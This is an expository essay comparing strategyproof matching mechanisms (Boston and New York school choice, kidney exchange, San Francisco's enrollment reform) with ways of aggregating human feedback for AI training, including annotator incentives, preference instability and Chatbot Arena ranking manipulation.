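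The losses may also overstate how much welfare strategyproofness sacrifices, because the comparison leaves out majority voting on each query, which is also strategyproof in the same model. Suppose 83 people prefer an answer, 17 prefer a refusal, and all of them care equally. A majority vote always selects the answer and loses nothing. Random dictatorship produces a refusal 17 percent of the time, which loses about a third of the possible improvement over a coin flip. The majority vote would do worse if the 17 cared much more than the others, so the better rule depends on whether people in the minority tend to have stronger preferences.

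When annotators always choose the response they prefer and each has the same weight on every query, ordinary RLHF has the same average effect as random dictatorship. In that case, ordinary RLHF already loses the same 26 percent of welfare, so a developer wouldn't lose more by switching.

Some of the loss would remain even if everyone were honest. Suppose 51 annotators slightly prefer a refusal and 49 strongly prefer an answer. Their choices split 51 to 49, just as they would if everyone cared equally. Halpern and colleagues explain that pooled comparisons generally can't identify the response with the highest welfare, even when there are only two responses. A developer who pools annotators' choices and judges a strategyproof rule against the highest-welfare response is therefore using a standard it couldn't reach from honest choices alone.

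Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider the goal of maximizing welfare while guaranteeing that nobody falls below a fixed level. In the chatbot data, this removed the worst harms, but average welfare fell as the guaranteed level rose. Most of that drop came from protecting a small number of people. Training gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the level, so it probably gives people a reason to exaggerate how badly a model serves them, as MaxMin-RLHF does.

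### Newer approaches and practical use

Researchers are also trying to learn mechanisms from data instead of deriving them from theorems. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews this work, which is most developed for auctions. A neural network sets the rule, and during training a second procedure searches for the lie that would benefit a participant most. Training then penalizes the network in proportion to that benefit. This can produce rules that perform well on typical cases but are not exactly strategyproof.

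The search is the weak point, because if it misses the best lie, the network appears safe during training but fails when a participant finds a better lie than the search did. The network can also fail when people's preferences differ from those in the training data. Some researchers therefore build the incentive guarantee into the network's structure, which limits the rules it can learn. Others try to verify the trained network mathematically, which so far works only in restricted settings. An and Du list incentive guarantees and resistance to strategic manipulation among the field's open problems.

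Kleine Buening and colleagues describe another approach, by Shugang Hao and Lingjie Duan, in which annotators give feedback in turn and the algorithm gives more weight over time to those who prove more accurate. This suits questions whose right answer eventually becomes known. When annotators disagree about values, the developer has no such answer to check them against.

The evidence for the main proposals comes from proofs, simulated groups and recorded choices, not from developers who have used them to train a released model. Economists tested the new algorithms for Boston's schools and the residency match on real preference lists before they were adopted. AI developers could run a similar test on the labels they already hold by training small models under several rules and measuring how much one annotator could gain by changing her answers. Some annotators may already have adapted their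 answers to the rule in use, as some families had in Boston's old school lists.

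## Whether people giving feedback have stakes and settled preferences

A strategyproof rule removes the reward for lying, which helps only if people want that reward and have settled preferences to lie about. Families choosing schools mostly fit this description. Most people who give feedback on AI models gain little from lying or from thinking carefully. The main exceptions are companies whose sales depend on the results. Unsettled preferences are a further problem. When researchers asked the same people the same moral questions on different days, the answers often changed.

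### What each group stands to gain

A parent ranking schools cares a great deal about the result and has a real chance of affecting it. She therefore has a reason to misreport her preferences if the rules reward it, and a reason to learn about the schools, as one Brooklyn mother did by touring 27 of them.

A paid annotator, by contrast, compares responses to prompts that somebody else wrote, may never use the finished model, and earns the same however it turns out. But she wants the developer to keep hiring her, so she may give the answers she thinks it wants. A strategyproof way of combining labels can't remove this incentive, because her reward comes from the developer and not from the model's behavior.

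Ordinary users care more about how a model behaves because it affects them. But each is one of millions, and a user who dislikes a response can rephrase her question more easily than she can change the model. When a developer consults the public on a model's principles, participants may care a lot about the subject, especially if it touches on religion or politics. A participant's vote could matter on a panel of 20, but in a survey of 100,000 she may answer mostly to express her opinion.

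Suppose a person's false answers have a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing how a model handles some topic. If the change is worth $20 to her, lying gains her a fifth of a cent on average, too little to justify the time it takes to work out a useful lie. If the change is worth $10 million to a company, the same lie is worth $1,000, and the company can pay many people to tell it. Strategyproofness is therefore most useful against organized interests, at least while individual users have so little at stake.

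### Getting annotators to make an effort

For paid annotators, carelessness is probably a bigger problem than lying. Suppose a developer pays 20 cents per comparison. An annotator who spends a minute on each one earns $12 an hour, and one who glances at each for 15 seconds earns $48. Paying by the hour removes this reward for speed, but it doesn't give annotators a reason to concentrate.

The usual safeguard is to include check questions that anyone who reads them will answer correctly. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. Each person answered 40 such questions, plus three or four in which one of the patients was already dead. In one group, 18 of 150 people gave a kidney to a dead patient at least once, and the researchers discarded their answers. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues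 (2025) ran a larger kidney survey that paid $12 an hour. They excluded 183 of 1,410 participants (13 percent) for failing checks.

Someone who picks between two patients at random passes a single check half the time and four checks only one time in 16. But a check question needs an obvious answer, so it catches only people who hardly read. An annotator can notice that one patient is dead and still not think about the difficult questions. A check question also can't catch someone with an interest in lying, who will answer it correctly and lie elsewhere.

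### Paying annotators according to one another's answers

When there is no obvious answer, a developer can pay annotators according to how their answers relate to other annotators' answers, which economists and computer scientists call peer prediction. The crudest version pays two annotators whenever they agree, but then both can get paid every time by always choosing the response on the left.

A better version pays each of them $1 if they agree on a comparison they both judged, and deducts $1 if their answers to two different comparisons match. Suppose the better response appears on the left half the time, and a careful reader identifies it 80 percent of the time. Two careful readers agree on a shared comparison when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of the time. Their answers to different comparisons match half the time, so each earns an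 average of 68 − 50 = 18 cents.

| The annotator | Her colleague | Agree on the same comparison | Match on different comparisons | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | Reads carefully | 68% | 50% | 18 cents |
| Guesses | Reads carefully | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always picks the left | Always picks the left | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Always picks the longer response | Always picks the longer response | 100% | 50% | 50 cents |

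If careful reading takes effort worth 10 cents, an annotator whose colleague reads carefully gains a net 8 cents by reading carefully too. Annotators who guess or always pick the left response earn nothing. But if the longer response is on the left half the time, two annotators who both pick the longer response earn almost three times as much as two who read (last row). An annotator gains from honest effort here only if the others make it too, so peer prediction offers a weaker guarantee than strategyproofness, which holds whatever others do.

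Peer prediction also works badly when people disagree about values. Suppose four-fifths of annotators prefer frank responses and one-fifth prefer cautious ones. An annotator who honestly picks the cautious response agrees with a randomly chosen colleague only 20 percent of the time, so she loses 30 cents per comparison on average. If she pretends to prefer frankness, she agrees 80 percent of the time and gains 30 cents. A payment meant to make her work harder therefore rewards her for hiding a minority view. A developer who wants to know how opinions divide would probably do better with flat pay and check questions, and could use peer prediction for matters such as factual accuracy, where annotators share a standard.

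### How companies have influenced AI rankings

The best-documented manipulation of human feedback on AI involves Chatbot Arena, a public ranking website launched in 2023. Anyone can enter a prompt, read responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, which is also used to train reward models. The press and the industry follow the ranking closely, so companies have a lot to gain from ranking high.

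In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed data from about two million of these contests, covering 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that the site let a few large companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions in a single month before releasing Llama 4.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the versions are all equally good. Suppose chance variation gives each version's measured score a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest of 27 scores will then be about 20 points too high, and the highest of three about 8. Every voter in this example is honest, so a strategyproof voting rule wouldn't help. The company gains by selecting what to submit, much as hospitals gain by choosing which patients to enter in a kidney exchange. Singh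 and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score and limit how many versions a company can test at once.

Votes on Chatbot Arena are useful for training models. "The Leaderboard Illusion" estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with openly released weights together received less than a third. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent increased its win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 percent on a test built from similar prompts. A company with more of this data can therefore fit its models to the site's prompts and voters without necessarily making them better at anything else. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models in the ranking, and they disclose this interest. Their evidence doesn't cover any changes the site made after April 2025.

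### Why extra accounts matter

A company or its supporters could also try to sway the ranking by voting many times. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that about a thousand votes were enough to shift models' positions in an offline simulation of Chatbot Arena without defenses. The researchers worked with the site's developers on countermeasures such as logins and tests for bots. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that filtering out suspicious votes reduced the effect of rigging but didn't eliminate it, and that an attacker with several accounts is harder to detect. Neither paper establishes that anyone has manipulated the rankings this way.

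Strategyproofness does not protect against this, because its definition assumes a fixed list of participants. In the earlier example, three evaluators rate a response 3, 6 and 6, and the median stays at 6 however much the first one exaggerates. But if she opens two more accounts and enters a 3 from each, the ratings become 3, 3, 3, 6 and 6, and the median falls to 3.

Random dictatorship has the same weakness. In a group of 100, each participant has a 1 percent chance of being drawn, but if one of them adds 25 false accounts, she controls 26 of 125 entries and her chance rises to 21 percent. Ordinary RLHF has no fixed list of participants either. As Wojtowicz and colleagues point out, it sets each person's weight implicitly, through who enters the labeling pool. Computer scientists call a rule false-name-proof if nobody can gain by taking part under extra identities, and few voting rules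 meet this standard.

A school match has little trouble with fake or duplicate participants because it assigns seats to actual children. An invented child could win a seat, but nobody could use it. A family that applied twice for the same child might get a better lottery number, but the district could easily notice the duplicate. Online, a person can easily create extra accounts, and each one pushes the shared outcome a little further in the direction that person wants. Developers who hire annotators individually are less exposed to this than those who collect votes from the public.

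### A survey that set priorities for kidney patients

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues asked members of the public which patients should get priority and built the answers into a kidney exchange algorithm (*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, 2020).

The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They first asked 100 people which characteristics of patients should count. Age was the most common answer, with 80 mentions, though the survey had used it as an example. Habits that affect health, such as drinking, had 53 mentions, and general health had 44. Only 18 people mentioned whether a patient had dependents. The researchers then described eight imaginary patients who differed in age, drinking and health, and asked another 289 people to choose between the patients in every possible pair. Each person made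 28 choices, for a total of 8,092.

The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to turn these answers into weights. A patient's predicted chance of being chosen over another is that patient's weight divided by the sum of the two weights.

| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drinks, healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drinks, skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
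| 30, drinks heavily, healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, rarely drinks, healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, drinks heavily, skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, rarely drinks, skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, drinks heavily, healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70, drinks heavily, skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

The model predicts that 81 percent of people (1 ÷ 1.236) would choose the first patient over the second. This doesn't mean they consider the first patient's life four times as valuable. Freedman and colleagues therefore used the weights only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the set with the highest total weight among those that reach this number, so it never gives up a transplant to favor a particular patient. For example, suppose a type A patient with a type B donor could swap with either of two type B patients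 who have type A donors. An ordinary algorithm picks one of the two arbitrarily, whereas this one picks the patient with the higher weight.

The researchers simulated five years of daily matching, 20 times for each algorithm. Both algorithms matched about 62 percent of pairs. The ordinary one treated the eight types of patient alike, while the new one matched the top type nearly twice as often as the bottom type. Almost all of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match, such as those with a type O patient. The results barely changed when the researchers kept the order of the weights but made them nearly equal, from 1 down to 0.993. Errors in measuring how strongly people felt would therefore have done little harm. Such errors matter more in RLHF, because the size of the gap between two scores affects how far training moves the model.

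None of the 289 people surveyed stood to gain or lose a kidney. Each received $1 for a survey that took seven minutes on average, with times ranging from 1.5 to 38.5 minutes. Freedman and colleagues present the work as a demonstration and say that a real exchange should consult patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff. These people would know more and take more care, but they would also have reasons to misreport their preferences. For example, a 70-year-old patient could improve his chances by ranking older patients first.

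### Answers that change from one day to the next

The definition of strategyproofness assumes that each participant has a single true preference. If an annotator prefers one of two responses on Monday and the other on Thursday, she can answer honestly on both days and still leave the developer unsure what she wants.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people change their answers when the same questions about kidney patients are repeated, in as many as ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers changed the order in which the patients and their characteristics appeared, so that people were less likely to recognize a repeated question. In the larger of the two experiments, 52 people answered enough questions to be included. When nearly everyone agreed on the better choice, people gave their usual answer more than 99 percent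 of the time. On three contested questions, they departed from it 12 to 14 percent of the time. Only 5 of the 52 never changed an answer.

These percentages understate how often two answers conflict. Someone who departs from her usual answer 14 percent of the time, independently on each occasion, will contradict herself in about 24 percent of pairs of answers. On one contested question, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it, so haste doesn't seem to be the cause. People changed their answers more often when their other choices suggested that they valued the two patients about equally.

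Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. Two models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80 percent of all possible comparisons, while models of two different people agreed on 73 percent. The figure for a hypothetical person who followed a fixed rule perfectly was 89 percent, because fitting a model to a few dozen choices introduces some error. Agreement between sessions was therefore about 9 points lower than for a perfectly consistent person and about 7 points higher than between different people. The comparison between these gaps isn't exact, because the models of different people used all their sessions and so had more data.

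In the larger study by Keswani and colleagues, 404 people completed at least three sessions and departed from their usual answers between 6 and 20 percent of the time, depending on the question. The researchers trained a small neural network on each person's choices and tested it on choices it hadn't seen. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent decision rules both varied a lot than for people who were steady in both. For the first group, models trained on one session usually became less accurate over time.

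How much this matters depends on how the developer uses the answers. Suppose 60 people usually prefer a refusal and 40 usually prefer an answer, and each person chooses the opposite 15 percent of the time. In a typical vote, about 57 will choose the refusal, so it still wins a majority. Random changes largely cancel out in a vote, but they do more damage to methods that estimate each person's preferences separately, such as personal models and the median algorithm described earlier.

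But some of the changes followed a pattern, with many people relying increasingly on the characteristic they considered most important as the sessions went on. A developer should prefer their early answers if they were getting tired, but their later ones if they were still working out what they thought. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, because they don't include people's reasons.

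Interviews give some idea of those reasons. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about the same kind of choice. Four changed their opinions during the interview, and six said they were unsure, some adding that more information about the patients might change their minds. Half applied thresholds or similar rules that a simple weighted sum doesn't capture. The interview seems to have helped at least some of these people form the preferences it was meant to record.

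### When people would rather not choose

Annotators usually have to pick one response even if they would prefer not to. McElfresh and colleagues tested how this affects the results by giving two groups the same 15 pairs of kidney patients. The first group, of 60 people, had to choose a patient from each pair, while the second, of 62, could also say that a coin flip should decide.

The 62 people who were allowed to choose a coin flip did so in 275 of their 930 answers, or 30 percent. On one question, 35 of them chose the coin flip, while 54 of the 60 people who had to pick a patient picked the same one. A developer who saw only the forced answers would conclude that people overwhelmingly favored that patient, when more than half might have preferred to leave it to chance.

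Neither dropping the coin flips nor counting each as half a vote for each patient reproduces the results of forced choice. Across all 15 questions, the more popular patient got 83 percent of the votes in the group that had to choose. In the group that could ask for a coin flip, that share is 89 percent if the coin flips are dropped and 77 percent if they are split evenly. The researchers statistically rejected both corrections. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71 percent of the people who wanted a coin flip would have picked the more popular patient when forced. They leaned toward one patient but didn't think that should decide who got the kidney.

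In a second experiment, the researchers compared several explanations for indecision. For 29 of 106 people, the best explanation was that they flip a coin when two patients seem about equally deserving. For 22 others, it was that they hesitated when both patients had a strong claim. For another 30, a neural network that gave no explanation did best. Since no single account fits most people, a developer can't assume that "no preference" means the same thing from everyone. Still, offering the option seems better than leaving it out, because someone who thinks chance should decide can't answer a forced choice honestly, even if the rule that combines the answers is strategyproof.

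### Language models in the same dilemmas

Developers already use language models in place of some annotators to compare responses, as in constitutional AI. Models don't need payment for their effort, but using them may not avoid the problems with human judges. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested models released in 2024 and 2025 on the same kidney questions that earlier researchers had asked people.

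On easy questions, the models usually agreed with most people, but their answers varied much less than people's did. Over 14 questions, people chose the less popular patient 17.3 percent of the time. Each model, asked the questions 60 times, chose that patient between 0.2 and 6.2 percent of the time. The models rarely chose a coin flip when they had the option. On the contested questions from Boerstler and colleagues' experiments, most models often favored the patient whom most people had not chosen. Many also gave more weight to drinking than to age, while people in Freedman and colleagues' survey gave more weight to age.

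Further training on people's choices helped only partly. With 3,960 examples, one model's accuracy in predicting individual choices rose from 58 to 77 percent, about the same as a simple decision tree trained on the same data. The models also learned to select coin flips, but more than 60 percent of those were on questions where the person had made a choice, and the models missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had wanted a coin flip.

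Newer models may do better, and a developer could check by giving them the same questions. But a model that nearly always returns the majority's answer is a poor substitute for annotators if the developer wants to find out how people disagree. A strategyproof rule for combining its labels would protect no one, because people in the minority would not be participating.

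## How matching systems won acceptance and sometimes lost it

A mechanism that makes it safe to report preferences honestly has no effect until an authority adopts it, and the authority can later drop it. Boston's school officials took almost two years to adopt deferred acceptance after economists first proposed it. New York's officials sought it out, and transplant surgeons helped design the kidney exchange they used. San Francisco plans to end most of its citywide school choice, although many parents wanted to keep it. People seem to accept a matching system when it solves a problem they already recognize, but an algorithm can't add places at good schools.

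### How Boston changed its rule

Nobody in Boston had asked economists for help with school assignment. In *Minimalist Market Design*, Sönmez (2023) recalls that he had failed to persuade the Turkish authorities to change how they assigned students to universities, so he tried to build a stronger case against the Boston mechanism. In 2003 he and Atila Abdulkadiroğlu published a critique of it, and a few weeks later the Boston Globe ran a story about their work. Parents told the newspaper it would be a huge relief just to name the school they really wanted.

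Sönmez emailed the story and four research papers to the superintendent, Thomas Payzant. District officials were upset by the trouble the story had caused and said they had no money for consultants. Sönmez assured them that the economists would work for free, and in October 2003 he flew from Istanbul to present the proposal with Abdulkadiroğlu, Roth and Parag Pathak.

The economists presented theory, laboratory results and the history of the failed British schemes. This persuaded the staff that families might be gaming their lists, but the staff wanted proof from Boston's own records, according to Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues. Gaming also mattered to the staff because the district used families' lists to judge which schools were popular, and gamed lists would mislead it.

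The records showed that some families strategized well and others badly, but not that a new rule would quickly give children better schools. The case for change therefore rested mostly on fairness and trust. In a memo of May 25, 2005, Payzant argued that a strategyproof rule "levels the playing field" by reducing the harm to parents who strategize badly or not at all. His staff told the school committee that the old rule made families gamble without knowing their lottery numbers or what other families would choose.

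At a public hearing on June 8, one father said he had been through the process 12 times with four children. He and his wife took dozens of calls from other parents each year, and he had to tell them "don't make your first choice your first choice". The advice made parents angry, he said, but those who never heard it were worse off. Another parent had served on a school assignment task force in 1985 and had wanted a rule like the proposed one for 20 years. The committee voted for deferred acceptance that July.

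### Why Boston rejected top trading cycles

A community task force had recommended top trading cycles in September 2004. The procedure appeals to anyone who has listened to frustrated parents, because it never leaves two children each preferring the other's school. When the economists asked about letting children trade places in this way at the June hearing, nobody seemed to mind at first, but opinion shifted as more people joined the discussion.

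The hardest case was sibling priority, which districts give so that brothers and sisters can attend the same school. If a girl trades her priority at her brother's school for a seat somewhere else, the two are separated anyway, and her priority helps a child who may have no sibling there. Officials felt that such trades defeated the priority's purpose.

Sönmez reproduces two further objections from the officials' presentation. The officials feared that families would list schools where they had priority, even schools they didn't want, thinking this would give them something to trade. They also thought hidden trades would make the process harder to follow. Deferred acceptance was easier to explain, since each child gets the school she ranked highest among those where her priority is good enough.

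The first fear was reasonable. In Sönmez and Yan Chen's laboratory experiment, students were less honest under top trading cycles than under deferred acceptance, though a later experiment found the reverse. Officials were judging both what the rule would do and how families would see it, and they couldn't learn the second from a proof that honesty was safe.

### New York and the transplant surgeons

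New York needed much less persuading because its process was visibly failing. In May 2003 the education department's director of strategic planning asked Roth whether the city could adapt the residency match, and that October the city adopted a version of deferred acceptance. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues compare systems like New York's to a patient having a heart attack and Boston's to one with high blood pressure, which is dangerous but has no obvious symptoms.

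The surgeons in New England also knew they had a problem. Their transplant centers had agreed in 2001 to arrange kidney exchanges, but they had no shared database of patients and donors and had managed only five swaps by the end of 2004. When the economists presented their plan, Frank Delmonico, the surgeon who had replied to them, objected to three parts of it.

In list exchange, a donor gives to someone on the waiting list and the donor's partner gets priority for a kidney from a deceased donor. This tends to take scarce type O kidneys from the list and replace them with other types. Delmonico thought better-organized swaps would make list exchange unnecessary. He also wanted to limit exchanges to two pairs, and he didn't want patients to rank kidneys that were all medically compatible.

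The economists built a new model around his objections. In September 2004 a regional committee of transplant doctors approved the exchange, which three economists and two doctors had founded. Utku Ünver, one of the economists, wrote its software and for a few years ran it on anonymous patient data. On one run that allowed three-way exchanges, it found one more transplant than he and Sönmez had thought possible. They investigated and found that larger exchanges would produce about 30 percent more transplants in a pool of 25 pairs and about 20 percent more in a pool of 100. This evidence helped persuade the doctors to allow three-way exchanges.

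The first plan gave patients with compatible donors a reason to join, because they might get a better kidney, such as one from a younger donor. The compromise removed that reason by treating all compatible kidneys as equally good. Many of these patients have type O donors, whose kidneys other patients badly need. Other countries copied the New England program, so Sönmez believes the concession has greatly harmed patients around the world. The economists might not have won the surgeons' cooperation without it.

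Kidney exchange also needed acceptance outside hospitals. American law forbids giving an organ for "valuable consideration", and some early opponents argued that a swap broke this rule. In 2007 both houses of Congress voted unanimously to exempt what they called paired donation. Roth explains that the name avoided the word "exchange", which made some people think of organ sales. Kidney exchange was still illegal in Germany and Brazil when he wrote in 2023.

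### Minimalist market design

Sönmez draws a general method from these experiences, which he calls minimalist market design. The designer starts by finding out what an institution's officials and users want it to achieve, often by studying its history. She then changes only the parts that defeat those aims, because features that seem pointless may serve a purpose she doesn't understand, and because officials are more likely to accept a proposal that looks like the system they meant to build. Boston, for example, kept its priorities and its central computer assignment, and replaced only the rule that assigned seats based on families' ranked lists.

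The method is meant for uninvited critics. A city that hires a designer already accepts that it has a problem, but an outsider has to show officials that their system fails by the officials' own standards. Sönmez therefore prefers models that closely reproduce a system's details. He contrasts this with the engineering approach of Roth and other commissioned designers, who have to deliver quickly and use simpler theory mainly as a guide.

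He cites two reforms made without economists as evidence that officials do care about gaming. England banned Boston-type rules in 2007, after its education secretary complained that they forced parents to play an "admissions game". In 2009, Chicago officials discovered that selective high schools were rejecting high-scoring students because of the order in which the students had listed schools. The officials asked applicants to submit new lists midway through the admissions round, before announcing any places.

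These cases support the claim about gaming better than the method, since nobody in England or Chicago was following the method. Sönmez is also describing his own career and chose the examples himself. A more basic limit is that the method takes an institution's aims as given. It works well when officials agree on their aims and have made a technical mistake, but it helps less when those aims conflict.

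An argument that wins acceptance may also turn out to be partly wrong. Terrier, Pathak and Ren (2026), in *From Immediate Acceptance to Deferred*, studied the English ban, which forced 16 local authorities to switch to deferred acceptance, while 49 already used it. The switch reduced the quality of the schools poorer pupils attended more than it did for richer pupils, mainly because selective schools admitted fewer poor pupils. Under the old rule, pupils with modest exam scores could improve their chances at a selective school by ranking it first. Deferred acceptance removes that advantage, and its removal probably favors pupils with higher scores, who tend to be richer. Boston's reformers were right that deferred acceptance protects families who don't strategize, but those families aren't necessarily poor.

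### What the successful reforms had in common

In all three American cases, the people in charge had their own reason to want a change. Boston's officials needed reliable lists, New York's had tens of thousands of students to place by hand, and the surgeons had a program that produced few transplants. A visible crisis sped up reform but wasn't essential, since Boston changed its system without one. In each case, someone inside the institution was also willing to work with the economists.

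The designers also compromised on points that mattered to people whose support they needed. New York kept its guaranteed places for top readers, even though they weakened the incentive to rank schools honestly, and Boston adopted the less efficient of the two strategyproof rules. Officials in both cities could describe the benefit without explaining the algorithm, by telling families they could now list schools in the order they liked them.

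These successes are few, and economists who took part in them wrote most of the accounts. Their list of helpful conditions may leave out some they took for granted, such as a single body with the power to impose a rule on everyone. Boston's school committee had that power, but the New England surgeons didn't, and hospitals across the country remained free to keep their easiest-to-match pairs out of exchanges.

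### Keeping a system acceptable

A matching system still needs work after adoption. Roth compares a marketplace to a house, which needs repairs as it ages and new wiring when its owner buys an electric car. Participants can also act outside the system in ways its designer doesn't control, such as making a private offer before the match begins, so the system has to stay more attractive than the alternatives as conditions change.

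Whether a repair works can depend on a profession's customs. When gastroenterologists wanted to restore their failed match, they first had to stop hospitals from pressing applicants to accept early offers. They adopted a policy that let applicants who had accepted such offers change their minds, so hospitals gained little by making them. The market for orthopedic surgeons looked much like the one for gastroenterologists, but the same policy proved impractical there because the surgeons felt that applicants in their field couldn't really go back on an acceptance.

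Some faults in matching systems stay hidden for years. Boston gave neighborhood students priority for half of each school's seats, as a compromise between neighborhood and citywide access. But according to Sönmez, this priority had almost no effect between 2005 and 2013 because of the order in which the computer filled the two halves.

Suppose a school reserves 50 of its 100 seats for neighborhood children and opens the other 50 to everyone. 100 local children and 100 children from elsewhere apply, with lottery numbers spread evenly across both groups. If the computer fills the neighborhood seats first, they go to the 50 local children with the best numbers. The remaining local children all have poor numbers, so the 50 open seats go to children from elsewhere.

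| Rule | Local children admitted | Other children admitted |
|---|---|---|
| No neighborhood priority | 50 | 50 |
| Neighborhood seats filled first | 50 | 50 |
| Open seats filled first | 75 | 25 |

Filling the open seats first would have given local children a real advantage, because those with the best lottery numbers would have taken 25 open seats and left all 50 neighborhood seats to other local children. In 2013 Boston dropped the neighborhood priority for the sake of transparency. Families could always safely report their true preferences, but the order in which the software filled seats had undone a political compromise that no one had voted to change.

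### New Orleans and the New York lottery numbers

In 2012 New Orleans tried a version of top trading cycles, the procedure that Boston had rejected. The Recovery School District, a state body that ran many of the city's schools, introduced it with a single application for traditional public schools and charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. *Minimizing Justified Envy in School Choice* describes the district as the first to use a mechanism based on top trading cycles, although San Francisco had adopted what other researchers call a variant of it a year earlier.

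"Minimizing Justified Envy in School Choice: The Design of New Orleans' OneApp" offers a new argument for top trading cycles. When each school has one seat, no rule that is both strategyproof and efficient for students produces less justified envy. But as the New Orleans system expanded, the district needed more complicated priorities, and the designers switched to deferred acceptance.

New Orleans's switch doesn't seem to have been a rejection by the public. The city kept its single application and central match, and families could still report their preferences honestly, but the new system enforced priorities more strictly. Boston had made the same choice after a public debate, while New Orleans made it after trying a system that let families trade priorities. This suggests that authorities find it hard to allow such trades when the priorities stand for a policy.

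In New York, families used to receive their admission results without seeing their lottery numbers, and parents campaigned to have the numbers released. Amélie Marian, a computer scientist who took part in the campaign, collected results from other families and used them to explain how the numbers affected a child's chances.

New York families can now see their lottery numbers, which makes the system easier to check but doesn't necessarily make people happier with it. One Brooklyn mother who toured 27 schools knew her daughter's number, but that couldn't improve the girl's chances.

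### The antitrust case against the residency match

In 2002 a group of doctors sued the residency match's organizers, several medical associations and hospitals. They argued that the match helped hold down residents' pay, because an applicant had to take the job it assigned and couldn't use rival offers to bargain. The suit wasn't mainly about the match's algorithm. In 2004 Congress passed a law confirming that running or joining such a match doesn't break antitrust law, and a court dismissed the case that year.

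Muriel Niederle and Roth had compared pay in medical specialties that hired through a match with pay in those that didn't, and found no sign that a match lowered pay. This is useful evidence against the doctors' claim, but the training posts they studied were more advanced than those in the lawsuit, and Roth had helped design the residency algorithm. The law ended the case before a trial could settle the question.

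The issue returned in 2025, when a House committee held a hearing on whether to keep the exemption. The match was still running in 2026. Most doctors take part because nearly all the jobs are in it, so high participation doesn't show that they are content with the terms. A resident may trust the algorithm to send her to the best hospital that would have her and still object that she couldn't negotiate her salary.

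### San Francisco's retreat from choice

San Francisco introduced its current system in 2011 to reduce segregation and give families fair access to good schools. Families can rank any number of elementary schools, and children from areas with the lowest test scores get priority over everyone except siblings of current pupils. By December 2018 segregation had increased, many parents were unhappy, and the board of education voted to design a replacement.

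Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021), in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, interviewed 13 parents, read online discussions and analyzed the applications of 4,594 children due to start kindergarten in 2017. None of the parents they interviewed felt they clearly understood the algorithm, and one said, "It could be bingo in the background for all I know." People called it "the lottery", and many thought it was mostly random, although chance only broke ties between children with equal priority.

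Some parents tried to game the system even though it was strategyproof. One had heard from some families that she should list as many schools as possible and from others that listing only two would improve her chances. The table compares children who had priority because of where they lived with everyone else:

| | With priority | Without priority |
|---|---|---|
| Got their first choice | 96% | 58% |
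| Average number of schools listed | 5.5 | 11.6 |
| Third graders meeting the English standard at the school they joined | 45.0% | 57.2% |

Robertson and colleagues suggest that the longer lists may be a sign of strategic behavior among better-off families, but the lists seem to be weak evidence of it. A family that is less likely to get its first choice has an honest reason to list more schools, and the researchers acknowledge that families with priority may simply have felt confident. The interviews are better evidence that people misunderstood the system, but the sample included few low-income families and no Black parents, whose children the policy was particularly meant to help.

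The last row shows that a high rate of first choices is weak evidence that a policy is working. Children with priority nearly always got the school they asked for, yet the schools they joined had lower test scores than those other children joined. Some families had no car and couldn't reach a distant school, and the district's Black parents' council had raised concerns about racism in mixed classrooms. The priority did help, because in the average school near these children only 31.6 percent of pupils met the English standard. But an algorithm that follows families' lists can't integrate schools if those lists differ by race and income.

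Another common complaint was about the number of seats. Some popular schools were too small to take every child in their own attendance area. If 100 children want 60 places, 40 will not get one under any algorithm. A better explanation might convince their families that the process was fair, but they would still want a place.

The district found it hard to agree on a replacement. In December 2020 the board approved a plan that would let families choose only among schools in their own zone. The Frisc's *SFUSD replacement for stressful school lottery delayed again* reports that officials delayed the plan, first because of the pandemic and then because of a dispute over closing schools. Researchers who had worked with the district since 2019 simulated many policies and found that none was best on every count. According to their abstract, quoted in Roth's *School choice in San Francisco* (2026),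 zones with reserved seats would reduce segregation and keep children close to home but limit choice. Citywide choice with reserved seats and priority by distance could reduce segregation further but would make school assignments harder for families to predict.

On October 13, 2026, San Francisco's school board voted 5–2 to develop a neighborhood-based system, although KQED's *SFUSD Moves Closer to Neighborhood-Based Enrollment in Historic Vote* (2026) reports broad support among parents for keeping the right to apply to any school. Many parents evidently valued choice even if they disliked how the district ran it. The district had heard that the process felt complicated and unpredictable, and it gave more weight to certainty.

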